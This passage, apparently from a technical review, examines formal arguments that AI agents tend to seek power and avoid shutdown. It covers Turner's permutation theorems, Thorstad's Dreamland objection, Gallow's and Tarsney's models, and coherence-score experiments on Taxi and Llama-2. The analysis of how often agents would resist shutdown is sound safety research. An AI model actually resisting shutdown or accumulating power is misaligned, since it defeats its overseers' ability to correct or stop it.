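(number of priors in D's orbit with f > g) ≥ (number of priors in D's orbit with f < g).

They compare this to a vote. Ties count for neither side, so f can win even if nearly all the voters abstain. If D is a single known reward function, the voters are its permutations.

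Permuting the states leaves an i.i.d. prior unchanged, so its orbit contains only that prior. An inequality that holds for most priors in every orbit therefore holds for every i.i.d. prior, sparse or dense. It also holds for any other prior that is unchanged by permuting the states, such as a version of USS that assigns rewards to states.

Counting permutations therefore avoids only part of the problem of choosing a prior. It leaves open which orbit the agent's reward function comes from, but it gives equal weight to every reward function within an orbit. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

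### The theorems

Let F(s) be the set of discounted visit counts that an agent can produce from state s, with one entry for each policy. F(s) *contains a copy* of F(s′) if some permutation φ, which swaps pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, turns every entry of F(s′) into an entry of F(s). In other words, after some relabelling, the agent can do everything from s that it can do from s′. Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues states that in this case

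POWER_D(s, γ) ≥most POWER_D(s′, γ) for every γ.

To see why, take a reward function R under which s′ has the higher optimal value, and let φR be the same function after the swap. Then

V*(s) under φR ≥ V*(s′) under R > V*(s) under R ≥ V*(s′) under φR.

The first step holds because everything the agent can do from s′ has a counterpart from s after the swap. The last step holds for the same reason in reverse. Every reward function that favours s′ therefore has a partner that favours s, and no two share a partner, so at least as many reward functions favour s as favour s′. Subtracting the current state's reward and averaging over a prior, as POWER does, doesn't affect the argument.

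Proposition 6.9 applies the same idea to actions. Suppose the visit counts available after taking action a in s contain a copy of those available after taking a′. If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a tends to lead to more POWER. If the only way from s into the states beyond the two actions is to take one of those actions, then

P_D(s, a, γ) ≥most P_D(s, a′, γ) for every γ.

Turner and colleagues say the required symmetries are hard to satisfy, and even the hub environment lacks them. An agent that shuts down collects a single state's reward from the first step onwards. The options beyond the hub all pass through the hub first, so none of them is an exact copy of shutting down. The proposition would apply if the agent had to pass through a "powering down" state before shutdown, because φ could then swap that state with the hub, and shutdown with one of the states beyond the hub.

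Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise their average reward over an infinite future. What matters to them is the long-run share of time they spend in each state. Let C and C′ be two sets of such long-run distributions that the agent can bring about from s. If C contains a copy of C′, and the two sets involve no states that appear in any of the agent's other relevant options, then

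P_D(C, average) ≥most P_D(C′, average),

where P_D(C, average) is the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up with a distribution in C. It follows that an agent with several self-loops to choose from tends not to end up in any given one of them. This doesn't mean that it avoids the state altogether. A robot that tends not to stay forever in the middle of a room may still walk through the middle. But an agent can't walk through a terminal state, so if shutdown is terminal, it tends to avoid shutdown.

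An action that leads to more POWER can still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a POWER of 2/3, but for a patient agent the first is optimal with probability 1/3. The first action lets the agent settle in any of three states and the second in only two of them, but the first takes longer to reach those two, so it is optimal only when the third state is the best.

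### Retargetable decision-makers

Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument beyond optimal policies. They describe a way of making decisions by a function p(B | θ), the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set B when its decision procedure has the parameter θ. The parameter can be a reward function or any other input that can be permuted. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then at least as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. If n different permutations do this and no two of them ever produce the same setting, the result is stronger:

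(number of settings in the orbit that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

For the Pac-Man agent that picks the most valuable ending, n is 2. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with five possible actions. For an agent that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many settings favour the other four actions as favour moving down.

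The condition is very broad. An agent that always picks the worst ending meets it, since one can swap which ending is worst. So does an agent that ignores θ and picks an ending at random, because two of Pac-Man's three endings involve staying alive. An agent that always chooses death, whatever θ is, does not meet it. Turner and Tadepalli see this breadth as a strength, because power-seeking tendencies then don't depend on perfect optimisation. But the random picker also counts as tending to seek power, although it has no goals and would give nothing up to stay alive.

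### The hub environment with rare rewards

In the hub environment, m permutations work for a patient agent. Each swaps shutdown with a different one of the m terminal states beyond the hub. So in every orbit where some reward functions strictly favour the hub or shutdown, those that strictly favour the hub outnumber those that strictly favour shutdown by at least m to 1.

Under a continuous i.i.d. prior, the ratio is exactly m to 1, so going to the hub is optimal with probability m/(m + 1), whether rewards are Gaussian, Cauchy or, as in the earlier calculation, uniform. With m = 10, this probability is 91% under all such priors, because it depends only on which reward is highest, not on how much higher it is. By contrast, having ten options multiplied POWER by anything from 1.8 to 9.6 under the priors in the previous section.

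This robustness has a cost, which becomes visible when exact ties are possible. Suppose each state has a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, m = 10, and the agent maximises its average reward. It strictly prefers the hub if shutdown has no reward and at least one of the other ten terminal states does:

0.99 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 9.5%.

The agent strictly prefers shutdown only if shutdown is the only state with a reward, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.9%. So it is about 10 times as likely to strictly prefer the hub as to strictly prefer shutdown, as in the continuous case, but it is indifferent about 90% of the time.

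How often the agent goes to the hub then depends on how it breaks ties. If it tosses a coin when both actions are optimal, it goes to the hub 54% of the time. If it picks at random from all the equally good terminal states, it goes to the hub 91% of the time. Optimality probability counts ties in favour of both actions, so going to the hub is optimal with probability 99% and shutting down is optimal with probability 90.5%, and reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

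Adding tiny independent random amounts to all the rewards would make the prior continuous and bring the probability back to exactly 10/11. But in about 90% of cases the agent's preference would be so weak that almost any drawback of resisting shutdown would outweigh it.

### How the prior and the discount rate can reverse the result

When the environment lacks the symmetry that Proposition 6.9 needs, the shape of an i.i.d. prior can determine which action is more often optimal. Suppose an agent can either shut down immediately or walk through a corridor of two states and then choose between two terminal states. Shutdown is worth its reward S at every step. In the same units, the corridor is worth

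(1 − γ)C₁ + γ(1 − γ)C₂ + γ² × (the better of T₁ and T₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the rewards in the corridor and T₁ and T₂ are the rewards at the end of it. The table gives the probability that entering the corridor is optimal under three i.i.d. priors. The exponential rewards are mostly small with a few large ones, and the exponential penalties are the same numbers with a minus sign.

| Prior | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ close to 1 |
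|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential rewards | 62% | 67% | 67% |
| Uniform rewards | 54% | 64% | 67% |
| Exponential penalties | 47% | 59% | 67% |

At γ = 0.5, most reward functions favour the corridor under the first two priors but shutdown under the third. With penalties, one very bad state in the corridor is enough to make the route unattractive, while a bad state at the end matters less because the agent can choose the other end state. Under this prior, the more common preference switches from shutdown to the corridor at γ ≈ 0.66. For a very patient agent, rewards along the corridor hardly matter, and 2/3 of reward functions favour the corridor under all three priors, as expected from Theorem 6.13.

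Averaging over priors can hide such a reversal. Turner proves that an optimality probability under a mixture of priors is the weighted average of the probabilities under each prior. At γ = 0.5, an equal mixture of exponential rewards and exponential penalties gives the corridor an optimality probability of 55%, although a different action is more often optimal under each prior.

### Splitting shutdown into many states

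The result of counting permutations also depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad illustrates this with the *Dreamland Problem*, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state stands for an internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. By the same theorems, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

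Thorstad argues that this puts Turner and colleagues in a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, since designers could offer their systems a Dreamland. Or they could reply that a sophisticated agent would see the Dreamland states as nearly the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely, because if 90 shutdown states are no more attractive than one, we learn little from counting the states on each side.

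The hub environment shows how much is at stake. With m = 10 and a continuous i.i.d. prior, a patient agent shuts down with probability 1/11, or 9%. If we split shutdown into 90 states with independent rewards, the probability rises to 90/100, or 90%. If the 90 states all have the same reward, it stays at 9%. Intermediate cases are possible too. Suppose all rewards are Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and the shutdown states' rewards are correlated with one another but not with the other ten:

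| Correlation between shutdown states | Probability of shutting down |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 25% |
| 1 | 9% |

The modeller's choice of states makes no difference to the agent, so it shouldn't change our prediction. The first row can be right only if the agent cares about each shutdown state separately. The dead buttons earlier raised the same difficulty.

A defender of the theorems should, it seems, accept the second horn of the dilemma. Offering a system a Dreamland would work only if its goals distinguished between different ways of counting sheep, and there is little reason to expect that. The defender can then argue that outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that often matter to goals, such as the number of factories or whether a disease has a cure. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's likely goals. The states beyond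 the hub may also need the same correction. If those ten states were nearly identical rooms, their rewards would be correlated as well, and the probability of avoiding shutdown would be below 91%.

### Whether permutations are relevant to real agents

Thorstad also objects that permutations are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. In the example, an agent in an environment with eight states gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value between 0 and 2, so it shuts down. If the agent maximises average reward, shutdown is strictly the best option in only 321 of the 1,680 different rearrangements of its values, but this doesn't make the agent any less willing to shut down.

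Thorstad doubts the most natural argument for the count's relevance when it is applied to agents that can learn values. The argument is that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other rearrangements. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 rearrangements of these values, 18 make a crime the best option. It doesn't follow that this person had a 75% chance of growing up to be a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list would hardly raise the chance.

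One can restate the disagreement in terms of weights. Suppose training makes each reward function in an orbit that favours shutdown w times as likely as each one that doesn't. In the hub environment with continuous rewards, a patient agent then shuts down with probability

w/(w + m).

If w = 100, the probability is 91% with ten alternatives to shutdown but only 1% with ten thousand. On this model, even careful training could fail in an environment with many alternatives. Thorstad's example suggests a different model, in which w grows along with m. People learn that crimes are wrong as a category, so their aversion extends to crimes they have never thought about. We can't determine which model is closer to the truth by counting permutations, because that depends on how training shapes a system's goals.

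Turner and colleagues claim less than the objection might suggest. They propose that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking in these environments. They also say that we do have prior information, because designers try to specify good reward functions, but they think it may be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems may therefore be most useful for identifying what a safety argument has to overcome. Someone who expects a system to accept shutdown needs a reason that distinguishes shutdown, or a category that includes it, from the alternatives. Thorstad's account of moral learning may be such a reason.

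Even a convincing result about shutdown would not be enough to establish the case for catastrophic risk. Thorstad points out that this case requires many agents to be likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that avoids shutdown to save the whales also counts as seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

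### Gallow's random desires

J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, reaches a weaker form of instrumental convergence by modelling desires differently. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to each way the world could turn out. The random draw of these numbers has to meet three conditions:

- The expected value is the same for every possible world.
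- Each world's value is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- The values of different worlds are independent.

Gallow mostly considers *grand-world* decisions, in which a description of the world includes what Sia chose, so two acts can never lead to the same world. For example, Sia may want to calculate the digits of π without interruption, and so object to pausing to seize resources, whatever happens afterwards.

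For one-off decisions, Gallow proves that Sia is exactly as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two acts A and B, so no act has more than a 50% probability of being the best. Gallow also gives a lower bound on each act's probability of being the best, which is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n acts, or 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

Within these limits, some acts are more likely than others. If the values come from a normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose an act that leaves less to chance. An act leaves less to chance when the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities is higher. This is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for four equally likely ones. When an act spreads its probability over many worlds, good and bad ones average out, so the act is less likely to be the best or the worst. If Sia chooses between one act with a certain outcome and two acts with four equally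 likely outcomes each, the certain one is best with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 30%. Gallow doubts that this bias amounts to a bias towards survival, because a novel and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by staying alive.

Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's current desires and towards acts that offer more choices later. The bias towards more choices explains why the hub can be best with a probability far above 50%. Sia can choose again after going to the hub, so going there doesn't have fixed consequences. If she picks a complete plan at the start, m of her plans go through the hub and one doesn't. If each plan leads to a different world for certain and the values are identically distributed, the hub is again best with probability m/(m + 1). But more choices later need not mean more power in the ordinary sense, and Gallow concludes that the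 biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

The symmetry condition on values matters because it excludes sparse priors, in which a few worlds are very good and the rest are worthless. Suppose each world independently has a value of 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. One act leads to a single world for certain, and another leads to one of 100 other worlds with equal probability. The certain act is strictly better only if its world is valuable, which happens in about 1% of draws. The uncertain act is strictly better in about 63% of draws, because one valuable world among the 100 is usually enough. So under a sparse prior, two acts can have unequal odds of being better, and the odds can favour the act that leaves more to chance.

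Gallow's assumption that values are independent is also questionable. The model treats the values of two worlds as unrelated even if the worlds differ only in the position of one grain of sand, just like the values of states in Dreamland. It is therefore open to much the same objection as a count of states. If the probabilities change when we describe the same outcomes in more detail, they partly reflect our choice of description.

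### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney drops the independence assumption and keeps only the three conditions described earlier: the prior treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of utility functions and gives complete indifference a probability of zero. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, choosing at some points and leaving the result to chance at others. Each plan produces a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes. Tarsney defines power in terms of the set of lotteries available to the agent, and compares two positions, X and Y, in four ways:

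| How X relates to Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | More likely than not chooses X |
| All of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set | Chooses X with probability 1 |
| X offers every lottery that Y does, and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose X as Y |
| After relabelling, all of Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's set | More likely than not chooses X |

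Tarsney assumes that an agent chooses at random between equally good options. In the second row, X expands the agent's options so that it can make whichever outcome it prefers a little more likely. Extra money or computing power might come close to this. An agent would then risk a bad outcome to move from Y to X, if the risk were small enough.

The first two rows provide a better reply to Thorstad than counting states does. Tarsney suggests that death leaves an agent with only one lottery, which it could often have had by staying alive and doing nothing. If so, survival offers everything that death does and more, without any need for relabelling or counting. Splitting an outcome into many states doesn't change this, as long as those states remain available to an agent that stays alive. In the Dreamland Problem they do not, because the agent has to enter at the start or lose the chance. If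 it could enter later, staying out for now would keep all its options open. This reply therefore supports delaying an irreversible choice, but not avoiding shutdown forever. It also depends on Tarsney's idealisation that an agent can get the same results by doing nothing as by dying, which fails if the agent cares about being switched off, apart from any other results.

The result in the third row is weaker because offering an additional lottery may not make an action more likely to be chosen. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down offers an equivalent lottery and one other. But the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the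 second, and these preferences are equally likely.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two sparse priors. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In position Y, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

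If exactly one outcome is bad, with a utility of 0, and the rest have a utility of 1, X is worth 1 because the agent can rule out the bad outcome, and Y is worth 11/12. If exactly one outcome is good and the rest are worth 0, X is worth 1/9 and Y is worth 1/4. An agent satisfied by most outcomes therefore prefers X, which protects it against the worst outcome, while an agent satisfied by few prefers Y, which gives it a better chance of the best. Neither prior quite satisfies Tarsney's conditions, since each rules out most utility functions, but priors that do satisfy them can be arbitrarily close to either one.

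A dense uniform prior gives a definite answer in this example. Multiplying out the two expected utilities shows that the agent prefers X only if

(sum of all ten utilities) > 4 × (the lowest) + 6 × (the highest).

On a scale where the lowest utility is 0 and the highest is 1, this means the other eight must add up to more than 5. They are independent and uniform on that scale, so this happens in 11% of draws. So an agent with dense uniform utilities chooses Y 89% of the time and behaves more like an agent with a single good outcome than one with a single bad outcome. If nearly all the utilities were close to the maximum, with only occasional bad ones, the agent would usually choose X.

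Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a limited sense, and that this is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could prefer any other position to that one. The results would be much less useful for predicting behaviour in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

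Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it may well fail and failure is costly. The hub environment illustrates how much the prior could matter. Suppose m = 10 and the agent is patient, but an attempt to avoid shutdown fails with probability 1/2 and leaves it with a reward of 0 forever. Under the uniform prior on [0, 1], the attempt is optimal with probability ½ × 10/11, or 45%, compared with 91% if success is certain and 9% if the attempt fails nine times out of ten. Under the sparse prior with rewards of 0 or 1, the attempt is strictly better in 9.5% of draws and shutdown in 1%, however likely failure is, as long as success is possible. An agent with sparse goals is usually indifferent to shutdown, but when it has a reason to resist, shutdown would give it a reward of 0 anyway, so a failed attempt leaves it no worse off.

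## Scoring a policy against policies drawn from random rewards

A reward prior can also help assess a policy whose goal nobody knows, by showing whether the policy is more common among optimal policies for random rewards than among policies picked at random. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* turned this idea into a score in early 2024. Xu and Rivera applied it to a taxi game and a language model in a NeurIPS workshop paper later that year.

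### A ratio of two probabilities

The score uses two methods described earlier for drawing policies. Uniform reward sampling (URS) uses dense random rewards, and uniform sparsity sampling (USS) uses sparser ones. The baseline is *uniform policy sampling* (UPS), which picks an action at random in every state and involves no reward.

The score of a policy π₀ is

G(π₀) = P(π₀ | URS) / P(π₀ | UPS).

A second version puts USS in the numerator, and a third divides USS by URS to measure how sparse the policy's apparent goal is. The 2024 post calls the score "coherence" and the paper calls it "goal-directedness".

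The two-state world from earlier, in which the agent can stay or switch, is small enough to work out exactly. UPS gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4. For a very patient agent with rewards on all four transitions, the scores are:

| Policy | URS / UPS | USS / UPS |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Settle in B | 1.42 | 1.27 |
| Always switch | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.17 |

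The scores in each column average 1, as they must in any environment, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. "Always stay" gets the lowest score in both columns, which fits the earlier finding that a patient agent almost never has a reason to stay in both states.

The third version, USS divided by URS, is 0.89 for settling, 1.12 for always switching, and infinite for always staying. So, strangely, always staying looks most like the pursuit of a sparse goal. This happens because rewards can be negative, and staying is optimal if the only reward is a penalty for switching. With positive rewards only, "always stay" would score zero under USS too.

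In larger environments nobody can calculate these probabilities by listing cases. Ten states and four actions already allow about a million policies, so a given policy would hardly ever turn up in a sample. Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore estimate the score indirectly. Toss a fair coin, draw a policy from URS if it lands heads and from UPS if it lands tails, and repeat this many times. Then train a classifier to guess which method produced each policy. Let c be the probability the classifier gives to URS for the policy π₀. By Bayes' theorem, if the classifier is accurate,

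c = P(π₀ | URS) / [P(π₀ | URS) + P(π₀ | UPS)],

and rearranging gives

G(π₀) = c / (1 − c).

A classifier output of 0.8 means a score of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the policy is four times as likely under URS as under UPS. An output of 0.5 means a score of 1.

The conversion is very sensitive near the ends of the scale. An output of 0.99 gives a score of 99 and 0.999 gives 999, but few classifiers are reliable to the third decimal place. The 2024 post therefore suggests going from UPS to USS in two smaller steps, with URS in between, and multiplying the two ratios.

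If the classifier's only input is the number of self-loops in a policy, it scores a type of policy rather than the individual policy, because every policy with that number gets the same score, including some that are optimal for no plausible reward.

The strict definition counts only policies that are optimal in every state. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of picking a wrong action in each state, its chance of being optimal in all 500 states of an environment is less than 1%. Both papers therefore suggest drawing a random tolerance along with the reward function, and counting any policy whose value is within that tolerance of the best achievable value.

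### The toy experiment

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 random environments with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had at least one self-loop. In half of the environments, they drew rewards by USS and computed an optimal policy. In the other half, they picked a policy at random. They then trained logistic regression and small neural network classifiers to tell the two halves apart without seeing any rewards.

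Among the descriptions of the policy used as inputs, the most useful was whether the policy stays in a state once it is there. Next came the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and then the number of steps before the policy starts repeating itself. Combining these improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and the neural network did little better than the logistic regression.

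Self-loops are so informative because random policies tend to have more of them than optimal policies do. If one of the four actions in each state is a self-loop, a random policy stays put in 2.5 out of 10 states on average. A very patient agent that can reach every state ends up in the same best cycle wherever it starts, so its policy has at most one self-loop. A random policy has at most one only 24% of the time. With equal numbers of random and optimal policies, the rule "call it optimal if it has at most one self-loop" would be right 88% of the time. At γ = 0.9 the rule would do somewhat worse, because less patient agents sometimes stay in a nearby state instead of going to the best cycle.

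The second input probably contains much of the same information. It adds up the exits of every state the policy passes through, so a policy that travels before stopping gets a higher total than one that stops at once. This may be why combining the inputs helped so little.

The 2024 post links these results to power-seeking because policies with high scores had fewer self-loops and passed more exits, as one would expect of agents that keep their options open. But one would also expect few self-loops from an agent that goes to one place and stays there.

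The score is also linked to power-seeking by construction, because it depends on how many reward functions favour a policy. In the hub environment with ten terminal states beyond the hub, there are 20 policies, because the agent has two choices at the start and ten at the hub. For a patient agent under a continuous i.i.d. prior, each policy that goes to the hub scores 1.82 and each policy that shuts down scores 0.18. A single-goal prior gives the same scores. An agent that wants to be shut down and always chooses shutdown pursues its goal as consistently as any other. Its score is a tenth of the others' only because there are ten alternatives to the single shutdown outcome. A correlation between this score and power-seeking is therefore weak evidence that goal-directed agents seek power.

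### When sparse and dense rewards gave the same result

Replacing USS with URS made almost no difference in the toy experiment. Xu, Ngo and Soto trained classifiers to tell USS policies from URS policies, but the classifiers failed. This surprised the researchers a little, because the same classifiers could tell either kind from random policies. But if two distributions are nearly the same, their ratio is close to 1 for almost every policy, so a classifier has very little to learn.

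In the two-state world, even a perfect classifier given one policy would correctly tell URS from UPS only 62.5% of the time, and USS from URS only 54% of the time. USS and URS policies are similar for two reasons discussed earlier. Patient agents with dense rewards often act as if they had one or a few goals. Also, a reward function drawn from USS with 40 transitions rewards at least five of them 90% of the time, so most USS reward functions are not very sparse.

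In another test, the score had almost nothing to measure after the researchers replaced the fixed outcomes with random transition probabilities, so that each action could lead to many states. Across 10,000 random reward functions, the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, which suggests that optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies. Making the rewards sparser did not change this. The result was similar but slightly weaker in environments where each action had one fixed outcome, chosen completely at random, and self-loops were not guaranteed.

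An extreme case explains the pattern. Suppose the next state doesn't depend on the agent's action. The best the agent can do is take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Since the prior treats all transitions alike, every action is equally likely to be the best, and every policy is optimal with the same probability. All scores are therefore exactly 1, however sparse the rewards are. Random transition probabilities come close to this case because the agent can't reliably reach a state or stay in one, so it gains little by planning ahead.

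However, the test was not very precise. If these environments also had about a million policies, 10,000 perfectly even draws would typically include some policies twice and very few three times. If only a quarter of all policies could ever be optimal, the most common one would still appear only about three times. The count would therefore have looked much the same if the true scores had been 4 for a quarter of the policies and 0 for the rest.

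### Two taxi experiments with opposite results

The next test used Taxi, a standard practice problem for reinforcement learning. A taxi on a grid of 25 squares has to pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop the passenger off at another. The model has 500 states, one for each combination of taxi position, passenger location and destination. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, 400 of these can occur during a run, and another four can occur only at the end of a successful run. The normal reward is +20 for a delivery, −10 for trying to pick up or drop off the passenger in the wrong place, and −1 for any other step.

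Taxi has about 10³⁸⁹ possible policies. The researchers used Q-learning, which gradually improves an estimate of each action's value, to train agents on random rewards instead of computing optimal policies for those rewards. They trained classifiers to tell agents trained on sparse rewards from agents trained on dense ones, and applied the classifiers to agents trained on the normal Taxi reward.

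They did this twice in 2024, first in a forum post in April and then in the paper by Xu and Rivera. The results point in opposite directions:

| | Forum post | Xu and Rivera |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | Terminal states only | 1% of states, picked at random |
| Dense rewards | Every transition | Every state |
| Training per sampled agent | 1,000 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
| Tree-search policies in the training data | None mentioned | In half of the data |
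| Classifiers | Ordinary and graph neural networks | Graph neural networks only |
| Rating of normal Taxi agents | Sparse-like up to about 10,000 episodes, then declining | Dense-like at every length beyond about ten episodes |

With so many changes at once, we can't be sure which one reversed the result. Xu and Rivera suggest it has to do with repetition. A taxi can collect the reward for a delivery only once, because the run then ends. If a random reward is on an ordinary state, the agent can collect it repeatedly. On their account, normal Taxi agents never settle anywhere, so they don't behave like agents with sparse rewards.

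This is plausible, but it explains only why Taxi agents don't look sparse, not why they look dense, since patient agents with dense rewards on states also tend to settle somewhere. A two-category classifier has to place every policy somewhere between the two categories, even one that resembles neither, so a "dense" rating may mean very little.

The change in the sparse rewards offers a simpler explanation of the forum post's result. A run of Taxi ends only when the agent delivers the passenger or runs out of time. If the post's terminal states were the four that follow a delivery, one for each destination, then a positive reward on one of them would train the agent to deliver the passenger, just as the normal game does. About half of the sparse rewards would have been positive, so the classifier's examples of sparse behaviour would have included many agents trained to deliver passengers.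 This would explain why other agents trained to deliver passengers looked similar.

A different problem is that a good part of the paper's "sparse" sample may have been dense in practice. The sparse rewards fall on one per cent of the 500 states, or five states. The taxi can't change the passenger's destination, so within a run it can reach only about 100 states. For a given destination, the chance that it can reach none of the five is about a third, and the chance that it can reach none with a positive reward is 59%. Xu and Rivera gave the other states tiny random rewards so that the agent would not be indifferent between many policies. But scaling all the rewards down doesn't change which policy is optimal, so an agent that can reach only tiny rewards should behave just like one with dense rewards.

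Further checks in the paper make it doubtful that the classifiers were measuring goal-directedness:

- **Scrambled policies.** Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The rating stayed about the same.
- **Swapped actions.** They then exchanged the actions in pairs, which makes the taxi drive north instead of south and east instead of west. The rating still did not change.
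- **Fewer self-loops.** Replacing about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place made policies look more dense, which surprised the two researchers.
- **A different share of rewards.** With rewards on 10% of states instead of 1%, the classifiers rated all the tested policies much closer to sparse.

A taxi that drives away from its passenger is not trying to make a delivery. Xu and Rivera conclude that their classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays where it is. This is puzzling because the classifiers treated frequent stops as a sign of sparse rewards, but an optimal agent with one clear goal should stop in fewer places than an agent with rewards everywhere. The classifiers may have picked up a side effect of the training method. Xu and Rivera call these experiments inconclusive and advise against relying heavily on them.

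The last check matters most for the choice of prior, because the same Taxi agents were rated differently when the researchers changed the share of states with rewards. A score of this kind means little unless the prior is reported with it.

### The Llama-2 test

Xu and Rivera also tried the idea on Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023. They trained copies of it further on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Language models normally learn from a measure of error, called the *loss*, that compares the model's prediction for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text with the actual token. Xu and Rivera treated computing the loss on every token as the equivalent of a dense reward. For the sparse equivalent, they computed it on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens per text.

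A classifier then learned to tell the two kinds of model apart from their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A test on models trained on Orca-Math, another set of mathematics problems, checked that the classifier hadn't just memorised features of one dataset. It rated models trained on one token as the sparsest, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens. When its sparse training examples were ten-token models, the classifier still rated one-token models as sparser, although it had not been trained on any.

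So the classifier did detect something that carries over between datasets. But there is a strong reason to doubt that it was the sparsity of a goal. Suppose a text has N tokens, with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N. The dense loss is their average. If one token is picked at random, the expected loss is

(1/N) × ℓ₁ + (1/N) × ℓ₂ + … + (1/N) × ℓ_N,

which is the same average. The same holds for ten random tokens. Both kinds of training therefore push the model towards the same predictions, and a model that is perfect by one standard is perfect by the other. They differ in how noisy each update is. One random token gives a much less reliable estimate of the average than ten do, and using all the tokens removes this noise entirely.

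The order of the ratings fits this explanation and the original one equally well. A simple test would be to train on all tokens but add noise until the updates are as erratic as with one token. If the classifier still labeled those models dense, noise would not be the explanation. Xu and Rivera warn that their classifiers may be responding to general features of the training process.

The analogy also fails because the model has nothing to plan in this test. A sparse reward matters in an MDP because the agent has to pass through unrewarded states to reach the rewarded one, so its earlier actions affect what it can collect later. Here the model predicts each token of a text that somebody else wrote, and its prediction for one token doesn't change which token comes next. A closer equivalent would let the model write its own solution and reward it only if the final answer is correct.

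Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The one-token classifier labelled a DPO-trained model as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera treat this as tentative support, since DPO gives one signal per text. Because DPO uses no explicit reward function, the forum post had predicted that models trained with it would not look very coherent. If both outcomes seem reasonable in advance, the test provides little evidence about which theory is right.

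Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside a network at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two simple tasks and then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that the goal can't be recognised inside them. Their warning is fair, but it doesn't refute the Llama-2 result. All the Llama-2 models started from the same network and changed only slightly, so their activations were much easier to compare than the weights of separately trained networks.

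### What a sparse standard favours

Rajcic and Søgaard also question the step from sparsity to goal-directedness. They ask how one could distinguish a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from a more specific version of it, such as winning in under an hour. In an MDP, fewer final states satisfy the second goal, so its reward function is sparser. But pursuing the more specific goal doesn't make the player more goal-directed.

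When rewards attach to states and agents can stay in them, a sparse prior mostly produces agents that go to a state and stay there. A policy that does this from every starting point will look typical of the prior, but several other kinds of purposeful behaviour will not.

One is any task that the agent completes once, such as delivering a passenger or collecting the ten coins from earlier. The agent may plan carefully and overcome obstacles, but it has no reason to stay anywhere afterwards. A prior with rewards only on terminal states would treat some of these tasks as typical, but only if finishing the task ends the run. The first taxi experiment probably treated some of them as typical in this way.

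Upkeep is another example. The most natural way to describe a caretaker who keeps ten machines running is with a reward in every state where all ten work, or a penalty in every state where any has failed. Either reward function is non-zero in a large share of states. The caretaker also moves constantly between machines and never settles in a final place.

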